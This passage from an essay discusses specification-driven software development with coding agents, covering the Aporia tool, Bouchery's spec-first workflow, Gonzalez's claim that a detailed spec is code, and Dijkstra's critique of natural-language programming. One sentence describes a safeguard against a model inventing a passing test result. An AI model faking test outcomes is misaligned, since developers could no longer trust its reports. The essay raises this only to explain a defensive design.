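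A tool can also raise some of these questions before the agent writes any code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a user building a system for reviewing conference papers. An ordinary agent might write a long plan containing the sentence "Reviewer identities should be hidden from authors". The user could easily accept this without realizing that the system could also hide the authors' names from the reviewers. The paper's tool, Aporia, presents each such choice as a separate yes-or-no question, keeps the answers in an editable list and turns each answer into tests.

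In a study with 14 programmers, participants' understanding of the program matched its code more closely when they used Aporia than when they used an ordinary planning agent. In the conference example, however, the user thinks of the second kind of secrecy himself, after a question about the first, and adds a rule about administrators that Aporia never asked about. For the coffee company, a question as basic as "Can anyone other than the person who paid cancel?" might make somebody think of gifts.

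### Writing the specification instead of the code

Paltenghi and Chandra want people to write and review specifications, and agents to produce the code from them, much as a compiler produces machine instructions. In the talk *The New Code*, OpenAI researcher Grove (2025) likewise presents the specification as the source for a program in several languages and for its documentation.

Bouchery already works roughly this way. Each change starts with an update to the specification, which a person must approve. An agent then writes tests in plain language, covering as many unusual cases as it can find, and writes the code last. It also turns the tests into a script that runs without a language model, so no model can invent a passing result. Each change includes a search for contradictions between documents, because they make it unclear which document an agent should follow.

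There is a good case for this. A reviewer can read a page about refunds more easily than thousands of lines of code, and is more likely to notice that the page doesn't mention gifts. Specifications used to go out of date because developers disliked updating them, but an agent can update them in moments. Bouchery has used his method on a real project for only a few months, so he can't yet know how the program will age. His review would also miss the endless pause, which meets any specification of what customers should experience. He relies on coding rules and automatic analysis for the quality of the code itself.

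Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), by the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez, argues that the saving is an illusion. Her main example is Symphony, a program from OpenAI that coordinates coding agents. OpenAI publishes its specification and invites people to have an agent build the program from it. Gonzalez points out that much of the specification is already close to code. It lists database fields, includes whole algorithms, and gives this formula for how long to wait before trying again after a failure:

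*d* = min(10,000 × 2ⁿ⁻¹, *m*)

Here *d* is the delay in milliseconds, *n* is the number of the attempt and *m* is the maximum delay, normally 300,000. The program waits 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, and never more than five minutes. "Wait longer after each failure" would be easier to read, but it would allow many other delays. Gonzalez concludes that a document precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to become code or something very like it.

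She also had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell from the specification, and the result had several bugs. Even when it ran without errors, it made no progress on a request to create an empty repository. Yet the specification was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program.

Gonzalez draws on the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). Dijkstra argued that instructing machines in ordinary language would not simply move work from people to machines, because communicating across the boundary between them is also work, and a badly chosen boundary can add work on both sides. He thought people should see formal languages as a privilege, since a few simple rules exclude a great deal of nonsense. He wrote that ordinary language feels natural because it makes it easy to produce statements "the nonsense of which is not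 obvious". The coffee company's sentence about refunds is a fair example, since it sounds clear and its problem shows only when somebody cancels in June.

Gonzalez and Dijkstra are right about details that somebody cares about. If the exact delay matters, the specification needs the formula, and writing it in prose is no shorter. But a specification can leave out the many details that code has to fix and nobody cares about, such as whether the program looks up a customer's address before or after her last payment. Paltenghi and Chandra's specifications were far shorter than the code and often worked, although their agents could consult the rest of the program. Gonzalez made only one attempt, which isn't enough to tell whether Symphony's specification lacked detail or the agent lacked skill.

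Dijkstra also had in mind a machine that carries out even an obviously mistaken instruction. A language model can often detect the mistake, and it has learned from its training data how companies usually handle refunds, so it can manage with less detail than his machine could. How much detail is enough therefore depends on the reader. But a model may also fill a gap with the usual answer when the company wants an unusual one. Gonzalez adds that agents can't read minds, and that mind reading wouldn't help much if the person's own thoughts were confused. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* recommends an intermediate amount of specification for most work, with enough structure to limit the agent, some examples, and automated checks.

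Treating the code as disposable would be risky. LeadDev's *Can you trust the spec?* (2026) warns that if every user has an agent build a separate version from a specification, there is no standard version to debug or secure. The coffee company could have a similar problem with a single program if it discarded the code and had an agent rebuild the program after every change to the specification. A refund for an unwanted gift might go to the sister in March and to the brother in April, even though nobody had changed the rule. If the company keeps the code, the program will at least keep treating gifts the same way until somebody decides how it should treat them.
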